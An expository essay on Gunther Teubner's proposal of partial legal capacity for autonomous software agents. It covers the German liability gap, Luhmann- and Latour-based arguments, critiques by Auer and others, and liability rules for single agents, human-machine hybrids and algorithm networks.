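# Gunther Teubner's proposal of partial legal capacity for autonomous software agents

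## The liability gap that Teubner wants to close

Partial legal capacity for software agents is a proposal in private law, which governs contracts, property and compensation between private parties. A software agent is a program to which a person or firm delegates decisions. The proposal would give such a program limited legal standing of its own without making it a full legal person. The program could make contracts in the name of the person or firm that uses it (the operator), and its wrong decisions would count as breaches of duty for which the operator has to pay.

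This version of the idea comes from Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt. He lectured on electronic agents as new legal actors in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007) and worked out the idea in a long German article, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018). With Anna Beckers, a private lawyer at Maastricht, he then built it into a scheme of liability rules, first in an English book and later in a heavily revised German edition, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024). Their complaint is that the law leaves a liability gap, because nobody is liable when software makes a harmful decision and no human being has breached a duty.

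### Persons, contracts and liability

Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to hold rights and duties. Human beings and registered companies have it, but a lorry does not. Two parties make a contract by exchanging declarations of intent, which are words or acts that show a will to be bound. Either party may use a representative, who makes the declaration in that party's name.

A loss normally stays with the person who suffers it unless a rule shifts it to someone else. Such a rule usually requires fault, meaning that the person who pays intentionally or carelessly broke a duty in contract or tort. Under § 278 of the German Civil Code, someone who uses helpers to perform a contract (performance assistants, or *Erfüllungsgehilfen*) is liable for their fault as for his own. Manufacturers are liable for harm that their defective products cause. Under strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*),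 the keeper of a few kinds of dangerous but lawful things, such as cars and aircraft, pays even if nobody did anything wrong.

Legal capacity can be partial. The legal scholar Malte-Christian Gruber gathers the German examples in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (2014). The legislature provided in the Civil Code that an unborn child can inherit, and tort law protects the child against injury before birth. Judges took the decisive step for the civil-law partnership, the simplest kind of German partnership, which two builders might form for a single project. Lawyers had long seen it as only the partners and their contract. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice gave it limited legal subjectivity, more than twenty years before a reform of partnership law took effect. Gruber points out that people had been dealing with such partnerships as actors with their own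 name and address well before the law recognized them as such.

A company awaiting registration also has partial capacity. It can buy goods and hire staff, because it needs to, but can do little else. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, uses this example to argue that anyone who wants to withhold a right from a full legal person has to justify withholding it, whereas under partial capacity each right has to be justified before it is granted. This matters a good deal for software, because nobody would have to explain why a trading program lacks a worker's protections.

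Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, dates the category's definition to the 1930s and recalls that it was used to disenfranchise Jews. It survived in court judgments on the unborn and on companies in formation. Although the category can be used to take capacities away from people, Teubner wants it only to give a few capacities to software agents, which had none.

### One bad decision, five claims

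In an invented case, a sales firm contracts to sell Mrs Brandt's apple harvest over the winter at the best prices it can reasonably get. It leaves the timing to a program that learns from market data. In November the program holds back 200 tonnes because of a forecast that any competent salesman would have rejected. The price drops from 60 to 40 cents a kilogram, and Mrs Brandt loses €40,000. The firm proves that it chose a program with a good record, installed every update and checked the results each week. Nobody could have foreseen the program's decision, and nobody can explain it afterwards.

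The customer's claims depend almost entirely on the prevailing German doctrine that a program is a tool in its user's hands, for which Beckers and Teubner cite the Federal Court of Justice. Her first claim is in contract, since the firm owed her careful selling. Because the program is only a tool, a court will look for carelessness in the firm's own choice, maintenance and monitoring of it, and the firm was not careless in any of these. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, a short summary of the article, finds it hard to accept that an operator who can prove that it broke no contractual duty escapes liability while the customer bears the loss.

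Next she turns to § 278. Had a salesman on the firm's staff made the same blunder, his carelessness would have counted as the firm's, and the firm would owe her €40,000. But on the prevailing view a performance assistant has to be a person, and a tool cannot be careless. (Teubner builds an argument from equal treatment on this contrast.)

Her position is worse in tort. She needs a breach of duty by the operator, the manufacturer or a programmer there too, and the main rule protects interests such as life, health and property, so it seldom covers purely financial loss.

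Under product liability, she would claim against the manufacturer. Beckers and Teubner read the law as of 2024 to mean that a manufacturer that has met all its duties is not liable here either. Even if it were liable, the rules compensate for injuries and damaged property, not for a bad price.

That leaves strict liability, but the legislature has not created it for sales software, and courts may not extend it to new dangers on their own. If the program had been driving a car and had injured Mrs Brandt, the car's keeper would have had to pay even without being at fault.

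Beckers and Teubner quote the private law scholar Gerhard Wagner for the general rule that if a firm has chosen, maintained and monitored its system properly, nobody ("niemand") is liable for a malfunction. The injured person therefore gets nothing. The rule is older than learning software, and one of the precedents they cite concerns a traffic light that failed.

The tool doctrine can also work against the operator. When a program concludes a contract, lawyers treat its declaration as the operator's own, even if the operator knew nothing of it. If the program had sold the apples to a wholesaler at an absurdly low price, the sale would usually have bound the firm. Teubner calls it an untenable fiction that the human user made such a declaration. He therefore objects to the doctrine both because it may leave victims unpaid when a program performs a contract badly and because it may place too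 much responsibility on the operator when a program makes one.

### Three risks and a catalogue of gaps

Mrs Brandt's loss is an example of what Teubner calls the autonomy risk, which arises when a program makes decisions that nobody can predict. His legal test of autonomy is, roughly, whether the program decides under uncertainty. *Digital Personhood?* (Teubner 2018), an English summary, adds two more risks. The association risk arises when people and programs work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The network risk arises when many programs interact and it is difficult or impossible to find out who acted or what caused the harm.

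The 2024 edition divides these risks into eight scenarios. Several are Mrs Brandt's case in another setting: care robots, automated investment advice, medical diagnosis, or a public authority whose liability depends on the fault of an official. In others, the cause or culprit is hard to identify. Beckers and Teubner's example for networks is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when Wall Street trading programs briefly behaved incomprehensibly and caused losses in the billions. In computer-assisted journalism, or in treatment that a doctor plans with a program, no one may be able to tell whether the human or the program produced the error.

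The scenarios in the catalogue do not all fit the word "gap" equally well. The one on contracts made by programs is partly a complaint that operators bear too much liability. The one on generative AI relies on the example of a lawyer who filed a brief citing a judgment that the program had made up. But that lawyer could have looked the judgment up, and a client who lost money because of the brief would have an ordinary negligence claim. The catalogue also gives no figures on how often losses go uncompensated. Its argument rests on the structure of the rules and on Teubner's 2019 prediction that the gap will widen as firms delegate more work to software and can foresee less of what it does.

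### Is an uncompensated loss a defect?

If Mrs Brandt goes home with nothing, it does not follow that the law has gone wrong. The fact that nobody pays for a loss involving software does not show that somebody should. The German legal theorist Marietta Auer makes this point in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), a reply to Teubner. She argues that damages are the exception. A debtor pays for breaches he is answerable for, and a chance loss stays with whoever bears the risk of the thing concerned. She thinks there is good reason for this, because the law should encourage people to do their duty without stifling them. She supposes that the great majority of losses outside contract involve no attributable breach and go uncompensated without scandal.

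This seems right as a point of logic. Hail could also have cost Mrs Brandt €40,000, and no one wants to create a new legal subject to cover that kind of loss. Teubner needs a reason to think the program's decision is different.

Beckers and Teubner offer an argument from incentives. If operators don't have to pay for the errors of autonomous software, they will use too much of it. Suppose a human salesman costs the firm €3,000 a season more than the program does, and his errors cost customers an average of €1,000 a season, which the firm has to refund. The program's errors cost customers €5,000 a season on average (a one-in-eight chance of a loss like Mrs Brandt's), and the firm refunds none of it. Counting everyone's costs, the salesman is cheaper, at €4,000 against €5,000. But the firm saves €4,000 by switching to the program, so it switches. Beckers and Teubner describe this as a subsidy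 for the most dangerous part of digital activity, the calculations nobody controls, and they find Auer's composure about the victims almost cynical. They add that the loss falls on whoever happens to be harmed instead of being shared across society.

The incentive argument is a good one, but it works better for strangers than for customers. Mrs Brandt could have asked for a guarantee or a lower fee, and in a competitive market she might have got it. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot had no chance to bargain. The argument also assumes that software causes a good deal of harm even when it is used carefully. Auer expects the law to respond with more objective duties for programming and using software, and with rules that put the burden of proof on the party in whose sphere the risk lies, though she admits that lawyers have yet to work these out. If courts required a human being to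 confirm every decision to hold back more than 50 tonnes, Mrs Brandt would win under the existing law of fault. Beckers and Teubner answer that even overstretched duties leave some harm uncovered, because a program may still go wrong when its operator has fulfilled every one of them. That is true, but it does not establish how much harm is left, and the incentive argument depends on the amount. Their case would be stronger if they could show that duties strict enough to reduce that harm would also make delegation pointless.

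Auer also has to defend her position. If a firm must disprove carelessness to a standard that no real firm could meet, she has in effect accepted strict liability. If firms can meet the standard, some customers will still go uncompensated, and she must explain why they should bear the loss when the firm chose the program and kept the savings. Blaming chance is fair when the damage comes from hail, but less comfortable when one party introduced the risk for its own profit, even if the law has long given that answer to people harmed by ordinary machines.

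Beckers and Teubner also argue from justice. They hold that decision and responsibility belong together and that the exemption separates them. They quote the philosopher Christian List, who warns that people and firms could delegate high-risk decisions to AI systems and then hide behind the systems' unpredictability. An operator who delegates for that purpose has arguably breached a duty already, so the harder case is one who delegates honestly, like the sales firm. In that case the argument works only if holding back the apples was a decision in the legally relevant sense, one that can be wrongful and not merely unlucky. Auer rejects this, maintaining that in law only human beings make autonomous decisions. The incentive argument does not need to answer her, since any rule that made the firm pay would end the subsidy, whatever the program's status. The argument from justice does need to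 answer her, and it is the one that gives Teubner a reason to ask for a new legal status as well as a new rule about who pays.

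## How software comes to count as an actor

Teubner can answer Auer only if a program's output can be a decision in its own right. To argue that it can, he draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who described society as made up of communications rather than people. In Luhmann's account, a firm is an actor for reasons that have little to do with the minds of its staff, and Teubner thinks similar reasons apply to some software.

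### Actors made of messages

Luhmann built on autopoiesis, the term the neurobiologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for systems that keep producing their own parts. Langford (2025), in *Between social science and cognitive science*, traces how Luhmann carried the idea from biology to society. In this theory, the parts of society are communications, each of which responds to earlier ones and gives later ones something to respond to. Thoughts don't count as communications, so if a dinner guest finds his host's story dull, nobody can respond to that until he shows it.

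A communication in this sense combines information, utterance and understanding. Suppose the guest coughs. The host may infer that he has a cold, which gives her information although he has told her nothing. If she takes the cough as a hint to change the subject, she treats it as an utterance, something he did to convey a message, and she distinguishes the act from the message. Luhmann calls this understanding, and it need not be correct. Even if the guest coughed only because he has a cold, a communication has taken place as long as she changes the subject and the talk goes on from there.

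In *Rights of Non-humans?* Teubner follows Luhmann in defining a collective actor as a series of messages rather than a group of people. Some of the messages must describe the series itself, and people must attribute events to that self-description as its actions. The firm that sells Mrs Brandt's apples meets both conditions. Its letters and minutes refer to "the firm" and its policies, and when a clerk signs her contract, everyone says that the firm has agreed to sell the harvest, even if the clerk resigns the next day. Teubner explains states in the same way, arguing that peoples and territories had to take the form of a state to participate in international politics.

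Teubner then extends the idea to software. In the abstract of his 2018 article, he defines autonomous software agents as "mathematically formalized information flows" to which people already attribute identity and action under certain conditions.

 

Teubner compares programs with firms partly to avoid the naive picture of a machine with a mind inside it. Other people treat both as the source of actions, but the parallel is looser than it looks. A firm's messages are already communications, and they include a description of the firm. The calculations inside a sales program become part of a communication only when someone receives the output and responds to it, and the 2019 summary does not specify what a program's self-description would be. In his 2007 lecture, Teubner himself warned that the model of collective action fails when applied directly to other non-humans, because it presupposes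 abilities they lack.

### Bargaining with a program

Teubner bases his explanation of why people treat software as an actor on double contingency, a term from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Double contingency arises when two parties could each act in more than one way and each one's choice depends on what the other might do. It arises when two drivers meet in a narrow lane, but not when a driver meets a fallen tree, because the tree will stay there whatever he expects.

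Teubner argues that people personify things to cope with uncertainty. When they cannot work out what causes a thing to behave as it does, they treat it as a partner and ask how it will respond to their next move. This lets them act, watch the response and adjust, even though they remain uncertain. They usually presume that the thing is a black box, that they are in a relation of double contingency with it, and that they can address it.

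Suppose the program selling Mrs Brandt's apples deals with a buyer for a juice maker. He types a bid of 55 cents a kilogram for 20 tonnes. The program replies with 58 cents, or 56 if he takes 40 tonnes. He does not know how it arrived at these figures, so it is a black box to him. He bid 55 because he expected a counter-offer, and he assumes that the program's reply depended on his bid. This mutual dependence is called double contingency. He also writes to the program much as he would to a salesman.

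The reply passes Luhmann's test. The buyer reads it as an utterance, an offer from someone or something. The information is that the price falls if he buys more. He shows that he has understood by answering that he will take 40 tonnes at 56 cents if they arrive on Monday, and the bargaining continues. Teubner would say that a genuine social system has formed between them, although a lopsided one, since the program has none of the buyer's mental abilities. He compares the situation to prayer, in which people communicate with God whatever His "reality status".

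The buyer may think that the program made the offer, or that the firm made it and used the program to send it. Both readings fit every step of the exchange. Teubner saw the problem in 2007 and conceded in a footnote that computers are not parties to the contracts. He asks whether they act as agents for someone who is. Luhmann's theory cannot settle this alone, because the answer depends on how people in a given market treat the programs they deal with. Teubner relies more on examples, such as playing chess against the computer Deep Blue, than on systematic observation.

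In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, the legal sociologist Alfons Bora (2019) suggests looking at "shifters", words such as "I" and "you" whose reference changes with the speaker. He asks whether software takes its turn in a conversation so that the reference shifts to it, and thinks it beside the point whether the software has a will. A sales program that writes "I can offer you 56 cents" seems to pass. If it writes "we can offer you 56 cents", the buyer will more naturally think of the firm. Bora maintains that communication, not engineers, creates authorship, yet an engineer could swap one pronoun for the other in a minute. The pronoun is therefore a poor basis for deciding who pays, though it is a useful clue to how people talk.

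### What Teubner takes from Latour

*Rights of Non-humans?*, first published as an article in 2006, opens with a trial in 1522, when a church court at Autun, in France, summoned the local rats for destroying the barley crop. Their lawyer raised so many procedural points that the court could not settle when they had to appear, and the rats won by default. Records survive of more than two hundred animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Teubner concludes from this history that who or what counts as an actor changes with how a society organises itself, and that scientific progress does not explain these changes.

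Luhmann counted only human beings and social systems such as firms as actors. He thought that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Teubner sees no compelling reason to stop there, and he draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who calls a non-human that takes part in action an actant. An actant only has to resist, meaning that existing knowledge cannot explain what it does and others have to adjust to it. It does not need empathy, reflection or understanding. Teubner keeps double contingency as the minimum requirement for an actor. Where that is not enough, he adopts Latour's hybrids, associations in which human beings supply the communicative skills that the actants lack.

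Teubner only partly follows Latour. Latour seems willing to treat natural objects of every kind as actants, whereas Teubner expects successful interaction only with a narrower group, chiefly adaptable software and domesticated animals. Latour also imagines a single collective that admits new members, while Teubner thinks that markets, courts, parliaments and churches each admit their own. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, trade unions had power in society but no legal personality, unlike the companies they faced. A trading program might likewise count as an actor on a market but not in politics or religion.

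Teubner sees animal rights as a defence of animals against human society, whereas in his view giving electronic agents legal personality creates "aggressive new action centers" against which society has to defend itself. Concern for the software plays no part in his account of how it comes to count as an actor.

### The legal test of autonomy

If every field has its own criteria, then neither success on a market nor technical features make a program an actor in law. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) object to colleagues who infer liability rules directly from the properties of computers. They place "socio-digital institutions" between technology and law, meaning settled expectations about how algorithms behave in a particular social setting. The same program could therefore be a tool in one setting and an agent in another.

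Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many thresholds for autonomy, including intelligence, rational action, learning and self-consciousness. Teubner rejects them all for legal purposes. Inner properties such as mind or feeling do not matter, because a program becomes an actor through the dealings in which it takes part. He does not require self-learning either. That would leave victims without a claim whenever a programmer, and not the program itself, makes the corrections. His criterion is decision under uncertainty, and a software agent meets it under three conditions:

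1. Its programming requires it to decide between alternatives.
2. It has to make the decision by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it for the future, and can only correct it after the event.

In a looser English summary from 2018, Teubner says that autonomous programs pursue their own goals. The three conditions do not require this, since a program that optimises criteria chosen entirely by its operator can satisfy them.

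A vending machine does not pass Teubner's autonomy test. It releases a chocolate bar when someone inserts two euros and presses the right button, and it returns the money if the bar has run out. It does not weigh the alternatives, and a technician can explain and predict everything it does. People can still make valid contracts through such machines. When trams acquired automatic ticket machines, German lawyers wondered where the meeting of minds was, and some concluded that using the service was enough to create a contract. The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act later went further by allowing two programs to form a contract even if no human knows about it, though it still attributes the result to the people or firms behind the programs. Lawyers can therefore make automated contracts binding without giving software any capacity of its own, and Teubner needs the autonomy test to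 show why that is sometimes not enough.

A present-day AI agent is a better candidate, and on a natural reading it passes the test. Suppose a restaurant group buys its vegetables through an agent built on a large language model that can search the web, write to suppliers and place orders. The agent has to choose between suppliers, balancing price, freshness and delivery time. Its developers cannot say in advance which supplier it will pick. It will give reasons if asked, but the developers cannot be sure that these reasons describe what produced the choice. After a bad purchase, they can change its instructions or retrain the model.

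The agent might fail the third condition if it is read strictly. The developers may be able to predict that 97 orders in 100 will stay within budget, and they can set a spending limit in advance instead of correcting mistakes afterwards. Teubner presumably means that nobody can predict or explain an individual decision within any limits set. Even then, the test depends on what the programmer knows. If researchers learned to explain such decisions reliably, the agent would no longer be legally autonomous, even though its code had not changed.

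The test also works better when applied to tasks than to products. Beckers and Teubner list generative AI, such as ChatGPT, among the new "autonomous quasi-subjects". But if the restaurant group uses the same language model only to draft letters that a manager checks and sends, the manager still makes the decision. Calling the model autonomous would then do little to help a court decide who should be responsible for the letter.

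### From communication to legal capacity

Auer thinks that Teubner's argument fails at several points. Teubner writes that the autonomy risk arises when software agents "actually" appear as actors, as several theories hold. Auer replies that a theory can model software as an actor without making it one. In the more careful 2024 edition, Beckers and Teubner say that algorithms, as technical artefacts, do not have the properties of actors, and that social practice determines whether they acquire this status.

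Auer adds that even a genuine social system need not become a legal person, because otherwise symbiotic ecosystems would qualify too. Given the choice, she would sooner grant legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. The comparison is a little unfair, since a pond does not communicate in Luhmann's sense, but her conclusion is right. Teubner himself supports it when he notes that social movements are powerful political actors but not legal persons.

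Teubner writes that once people delegate decisions under uncertainty to software, the law is compelled to recognise the software's capacity to act. This is hard to reconcile with his view, as Langford explains it, that the legal system creates legal persons through its own communications. If the law creates its own persons, no fact about markets can compel it to create another. Sociology can show that a legal status for software is possible and would match how people behave, but not that anyone ought to create one. The pressure to do so has to come from the liability gap and the judgment that it is wrong to leave the victims uncompensated.

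Auer's other main objection concerns the word "autonomy". Unpredictable decisions seem to her a technical risk like those in building or road traffic. In private law, autonomy means the ability to arrange one's own affairs on one's own responsibility, for instance by making contracts. (She describes Teubner's test as covering decisions that nobody can correct afterwards, whereas he says that a programmer can correct them only afterwards, but her objection does not turn on this.)

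The comparison with building risks is weak. Wind that brings down scaffolding is unpredictable, but nobody has delegated a choice to it, and it doesn't optimise anything. Her point about private law is harder to answer. A program that holds back 200 tonnes of apples has no affairs of its own to arrange. Teubner could reply that a representative also arranges someone else's affairs, and that a narrow capacity requires only a narrow sense of autonomy. He would still have to explain why a court must grant the program any capacity before judging its decision. A judge could compare the decision with what a competent salesman would have done, find it wrong and make the firm pay, while still treating the program as a tool.

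Teubner and Auer also disagree about human dignity, which some German scholars invoke to block any legal standing for software. Teubner finds this contradictory. He argues that if delegating decisions to algorithms violates the constitution, lawmakers should ban it, and if they allow it, lawyers should not pretend that no delegation has taken place. Auer answers that there is nothing to ban, because in her view only humans can make autonomous decisions. Each conclusion follows from its author's definition of a decision, so neither argument gives the other side much reason to change its view.

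Catrin Misselhorn's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) also centers on agency and responsibility. It examines the philosophical premises of Teubner's article, which she calls pathbreaking. Many philosophers hold that an agent deserves blame only if it can grasp reasons for acting. Teubner's test does not require this, and he expressly refuses to make a "digital conscience" a condition. A program could therefore breach a duty in Teubner's sense without being blameworthy by these philosophers' standard.

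Bora is much more sympathetic to Teubner than Auer is. He finds it almost compelling, from a sociologist's point of view, to replace assumptions about human nature with chains of messages, but he has reservations about the vocabulary. He prefers to speak of different modes of autonomy, because "degrees" implies a scale that nobody has defined. He also doubts that "action" is the right word for what happens in a network of programs, since an action requires an actor.

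He would rather describe software as an ultimate address, where people stop asking who was behind a communication. He compares such addresses to the vanishing points that an artist introduces to order a perspective drawing. In the liability gap, no one is held responsible unless people are willing to attribute the decision to the program itself. Legal status is then a practical device, less mysterious than talk of digital subjects suggests. But Bora expects the liability risks to fall on the address, and a sales program has no money, so Mrs Brandt would still need a rule that extends her claim from the program to the firm.

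## Three legal statuses and their liability rules

Under Teubner's rule, a sales firm has to pay for its program's bad decision as it would for a salesman's, and the program receives just enough legal capacity for its decision to count as a breach. He designed this status for what he calls an actant, a software agent that works alone for an operator. In *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022), he and Beckers present it alongside rules for two other situations. Where people and programs decide together, as a hybrid, the businesses behind them share liability. Where many programs interact and nobody can identify which one is responsible, the law treats their activities as a risk pool and an industry fund pays.

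### What the single agent could do in law

Partial capacity would let a program act for its operator without owning or paying anything.

Schirmer defends a halfway status of this kind as a way to avoid what he calls the "humanization trap". In Western law, he argues, full legal personality is primarily a moral matter, because the law is morally required to treat human beings as persons. A program with full personality would have the same legal status as humans and could claim constitutional rights. Partial capacity is instead based on function, and for now he sees autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants". A self-driving car, for example, drives to take its passenger somewhere, not for the sake of driving. Schirmer allows that such systems might one day need protection from their masters, but he doesn't think the law has to settle that yet.

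Full legal personhood may be less risky than Teubner fears. A limited company is a full legal person without every right a human has, and it is uncontroversial that it cannot marry. But companies do have some constitutional rights, such as the protection of their property, so his worry has some basis.

### Making contracts

When the program offers the juice maker's buyer 40 tonnes at 56 cents, Teubner would treat the offer as the program's own declaration, made in the firm's name. The contract is between the firm and the juice maker, and the program is only the firm's representative.

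One objection to treating a program's output as a binding declaration is that a program has no will to declare. Lawyers once required a person to be aware that he was making a binding declaration. In a classic textbook case, a man at a wine auction waves to a friend and the auctioneer takes the wave for a bid. According to Teubner, the Federal Court of Justice now applies an objective test instead, asking whether others may understand the conduct as binding and whether the person carelessly failed to realise that they would. Teubner thinks a programmer can build knowledge of such social norms into software.

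In *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012), the same court held that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system itself. A man had booked two return flights from Dresden to Larnaca on an airline's website and typed "noch unbekannt" (still unknown) for both names of the second passenger. The form warned that he could not change a name after booking. The system confirmed the booking anyway, and the airline collected €365.42. When he phoned to give his companion's name, the airline refused to add it, so he flew alone and sued. The court interpreted the messages as a human recipient could fairly understand them and found that the parties had made no contract for the second seat. The man recovered half the fare, €182.71, but received no compensation for the lost seat.

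The court's wording is general, but a booking form that accepts whatever the customer types is an easy case. The form does not weigh alternatives, so it fails Teubner's test of autonomy, and Teubner too could call it a tool. The judges did not have to consider a program that sets its own prices.

Auer thinks the analogy with representation is circular. It requires something comparable to a representative's own declaration, and she accuses Teubner of inventing one to meet that requirement. She compares this to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. In her view, the objective test does not solve this problem, since it does not imply that any social norm treats a program's output as the program's own declaration.

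She is right that the test proves too little, since it explains why the buyer may rely on the offer of 56 cents but not whose offer it was. Teubner's best answer is that if traders treat programs as negotiating partners, the norm already exists and judges can adopt it, as they did for the civil-law partnership. That would remove the circularity, but only with evidence that traders in the market concerned treat programs this way.

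Treating the program as a representative changes the outcome when it exceeds its authority. Suppose the firm authorises it to sell at 50 cents a kilo or more, and it sells 20 tonnes at 30 cents. Under the tool doctrine, the firm usually has to deliver and receives €4,000 less than its minimum price. Under the law of representation, the firm could normally refuse the sale, unless it had given the buyer reason to trust in the program's authority. If the representative were human, the buyer could then claim compensation from that person, but a program has no money to pay it.

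Auer argues that the threat of this claim keeps human representatives within their authority, and that a program cannot respond to it. She proposes that engineers build the limits into the program from the start. Code can easily enforce a minimum price, but this approach works less well for an instruction to get the best price reasonably available. Teubner does not explain in his 2019 summary who would compensate the disappointed buyer. If the firm must, the result is much the same as under the tool doctrine, but if nobody must, his solution creates a small liability gap.

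### Carrying contracts out

Mrs Brandt's complaint is about how the firm performed its duties. Teubner would make the program a performance assistant under § 278, so it could fulfil those duties and therefore also breach them. Any competent salesman would have rejected the forecast, so the firm would owe her €40,000 no matter how carefully it had chosen and supervised the program.

German private law measures negligence by the care that a situation requires, so a trainee who does his best can still be negligent. A court would therefore not have to find a careless state of mind in the software. Teubner expects the software's lack of mental states to cause even less difficulty in judging negligence than in forming contracts.

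The court would still have to choose a standard for judging the program's conduct, and that choice can decide a case. Beckers and Teubner discuss a "reasonable algorithm" in the 2024 edition. Suppose a sales program fails to change its selling plan after a frost report at three in the morning, and the price moves before breakfast. No salesman would have read the report in time, but any comparable program would have. The program was therefore careless if the court compares it with other programs, but not if the court compares it with a salesman.

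Teubner's main argument for extending § 278 is equal treatment. A firm that would have to pay for a salesman's breach should not avoid liability by giving the same task to a program. Auer rejects the comparison because she bases liability for helpers on the firm's threat to recover its money from them, and this threat cannot make a program more careful.

Her objection seems weak insofar as it relies on the firm recovering money from the helper. Under § 278 the customer can claim from the firm even if the firm recovers nothing from its employee, and German labour law protects employees who were only slightly careless. Beckers and Teubner aim their incentives at the people who operate, produce and program the software. A firm that has to pay for bad decisions will look for a better program or leave fewer decisions to the software.

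Equal treatment also depends on choosing the right comparison. If the firm stored the apples in a cold room and the cooling failed despite proper maintenance, it would not normally be liable for the rot. Teubner compares the sales program with a salesman, but someone who sees the program as a complicated cooling unit will reach the opposite result by the same principle. He therefore needs his test of autonomy to justify comparing the program with a person.

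### Wrongs outside contract

In tort, the program itself can commit the wrong. If a delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian, the operator pays if the manoeuvre fell below the required standard of care. If a program damages someone's reputation, the court may have to weigh both sides' interests before it can call the act unlawful. Teubner takes this as a reason to judge the program's decision as well as what it caused.

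In the 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner bring contract and tort together in one rule, which they call principal-agent liability. It applies under five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. Its action breaches a duty of care in contract or tort.
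5. The claimant can prove that the action caused the damage.

The operator alone is then liable as principal, because he took on the risk of delegating. The manufacturer is still liable for its own failings under product liability law. Compensation follows the ordinary rules of contract and tort and can cover more than injuries and damaged property.

Requiring the error to be inexplicable is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. A firm is liable for a salesman's mistake even when the cause of it is understood. Under this rule, Mrs Brandt might lose her claim if an engineer could work out afterwards why the program relied on the November forecast, although the mistake was just as bad. Beckers and Teubner would do better to use inexplicability to identify autonomous programs in general, without requiring it again for each error.

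The equal-treatment argument also supports the five conditions less well in German tort law. Under § 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for a helper's wrong by proving that he chose and supervised the helper carefully. The five conditions contain no such defence, so they would put the operator of a delivery robot in a worse position than the employer of a human courier. The argument is stronger in English and American law, which generally make employers liable for their employees' torts without that defence.

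Beckers and Teubner apply their rule to what they describe as the first known lawsuit over investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm. Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, claimed $23 million from the investment broker Raffaele Costa. A supercomputer called K1 was supposed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and predict US stock futures. It looked promising in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018 Li lost more than $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level.

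Li could first try to prove that Costa had broken his own duties as a broker. If that failed, Beckers and Teubner would ask whether Costa had agreed to manage Li's portfolio and had delegated the work to K1. If so, K1's breach would count as Costa's. Beckers and Teubner think courts could recognise the legal capacity K1 would need for this without waiting for legislation.

They assert that the stop-loss order was unlawful, but the facts they give do not establish this. Such orders exist to limit losses, and a careful human manager might have placed the same one. Li would have to show that K1 managed the money worse than the contract allowed, because the loss alone is not enough. If K1 placed the order under a fixed rule, a programmer could explain the order, and the case would fall outside principal-agent liability.

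### Hybrids and network liability

Beckers and Teubner illustrate hybrids with a partly fictional version of the Panama Papers investigation, in which an international group of journalists used software to mark, sort and select documents about illegal tax practices. In their version, the group accuses a company that had no part in these practices. The software worked as its programmers intended and the journalists checked its results diligently, yet together they made a mistake that nobody can trace to either side alone.

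The law would then attribute the decision to the human-machine association. The victim must prove that this joint decision was unlawful and caused the damage, but does not have to separate the human and machine contributions. The producers, programmers, traders and human members of the network are liable. The victim normally sues the producer as the network's hub, and the producer recovers from the others according to how much each benefits from the association and controls it. If the damages are €300,000 and the shares are 50 per cent for the producer, 40 for the news organisation and 10 for a software dealer, the producer pays the full sum and recovers €150,000 from the other two.

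The article contains no formula for combining benefit with control, so a producer with most of the control and little of the profit could argue for almost any share. The hub is also not always obvious, since Beckers and Teubner accept that in journalism it may be the news organisation.

The journalism example is also problematic because, under German press law, a newspaper generally owes no damages for a false report if it researched the story carefully enough. If the journalists and the software both met that standard, it is hard to see what made their joint decision unlawful. Network liability would penalise them for research that might have been excusable without the software. It suits a case in which either a doctor or a diagnostic program clearly fell short, but nobody can tell which.

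### Risk pools and an industry fund

After the flash crash of 2010, US authorities accused a single trader of placing false orders to mislead other traders' algorithms. Beckers and Teubner accept that his conduct set off the crash, but they blame most of the damage on similarly programmed algorithms that reinforced one another faster than any human could intervene. They consider the search for a responsible actor futile.

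Their alternative is a fund under the financial market authorities, modelled on the American Superfund for environmental damage. Users and producers of trading algorithms would pay a fairly small access fee in proportion to their market share, so a firm with 4 per cent of the market would contribute €2 million to a fund of €50 million. After a disaster, the authority could also call on the firms best able to solve the problem, whatever their share. It could order them to undo the damage, slow down their trading or, as a last resort, shut a system down.

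Under the 2023 rules, the fund compensates victims only if the interconnected algorithms have breached a legal duty, so ordinary market swings do not qualify. This limit is sensible, but it may exclude the case that inspired the fund. In the problem Beckers and Teubner describe, each algorithm acts correctly on its own. They identify the trader's breach in 2010 but do not name a rule that the other algorithms broke.

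A fee based on market share also charges cautious and reckless firms alike, so much of the incentive to be careful has to come from the authority's later orders. Those orders would need to apply across borders. According to Tomàs Gabriel García-Micó's 2023 review of the English book, Beckers and Teubner think a worldwide agreement would be hard to achieve and suggest a European standard that other countries might follow.

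### From three kinds of legal person to one

In 2018 Teubner wrote that all three solutions confer limited legal personhood "to actants, to hybrids, or to risk pools". The hybrid, a human-machine association, would itself be a party to contracts. A year later he conceded that personification reaches its limits when algorithms form a network. By 2023 Beckers and Teubner reserved limited personhood for the single agent. They still considered giving the hybrid rights and duties, but favoured network liability, under which the program is merely a node.

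The change is not quite complete, because at the end of the same article they again mention legal personality for human-algorithm associations. In the 2024 edition they propose that future law grant hybrids full legal subjectivity. García-Micó reads the English book as giving limited capacity to the network and none to the algorithms inside it.

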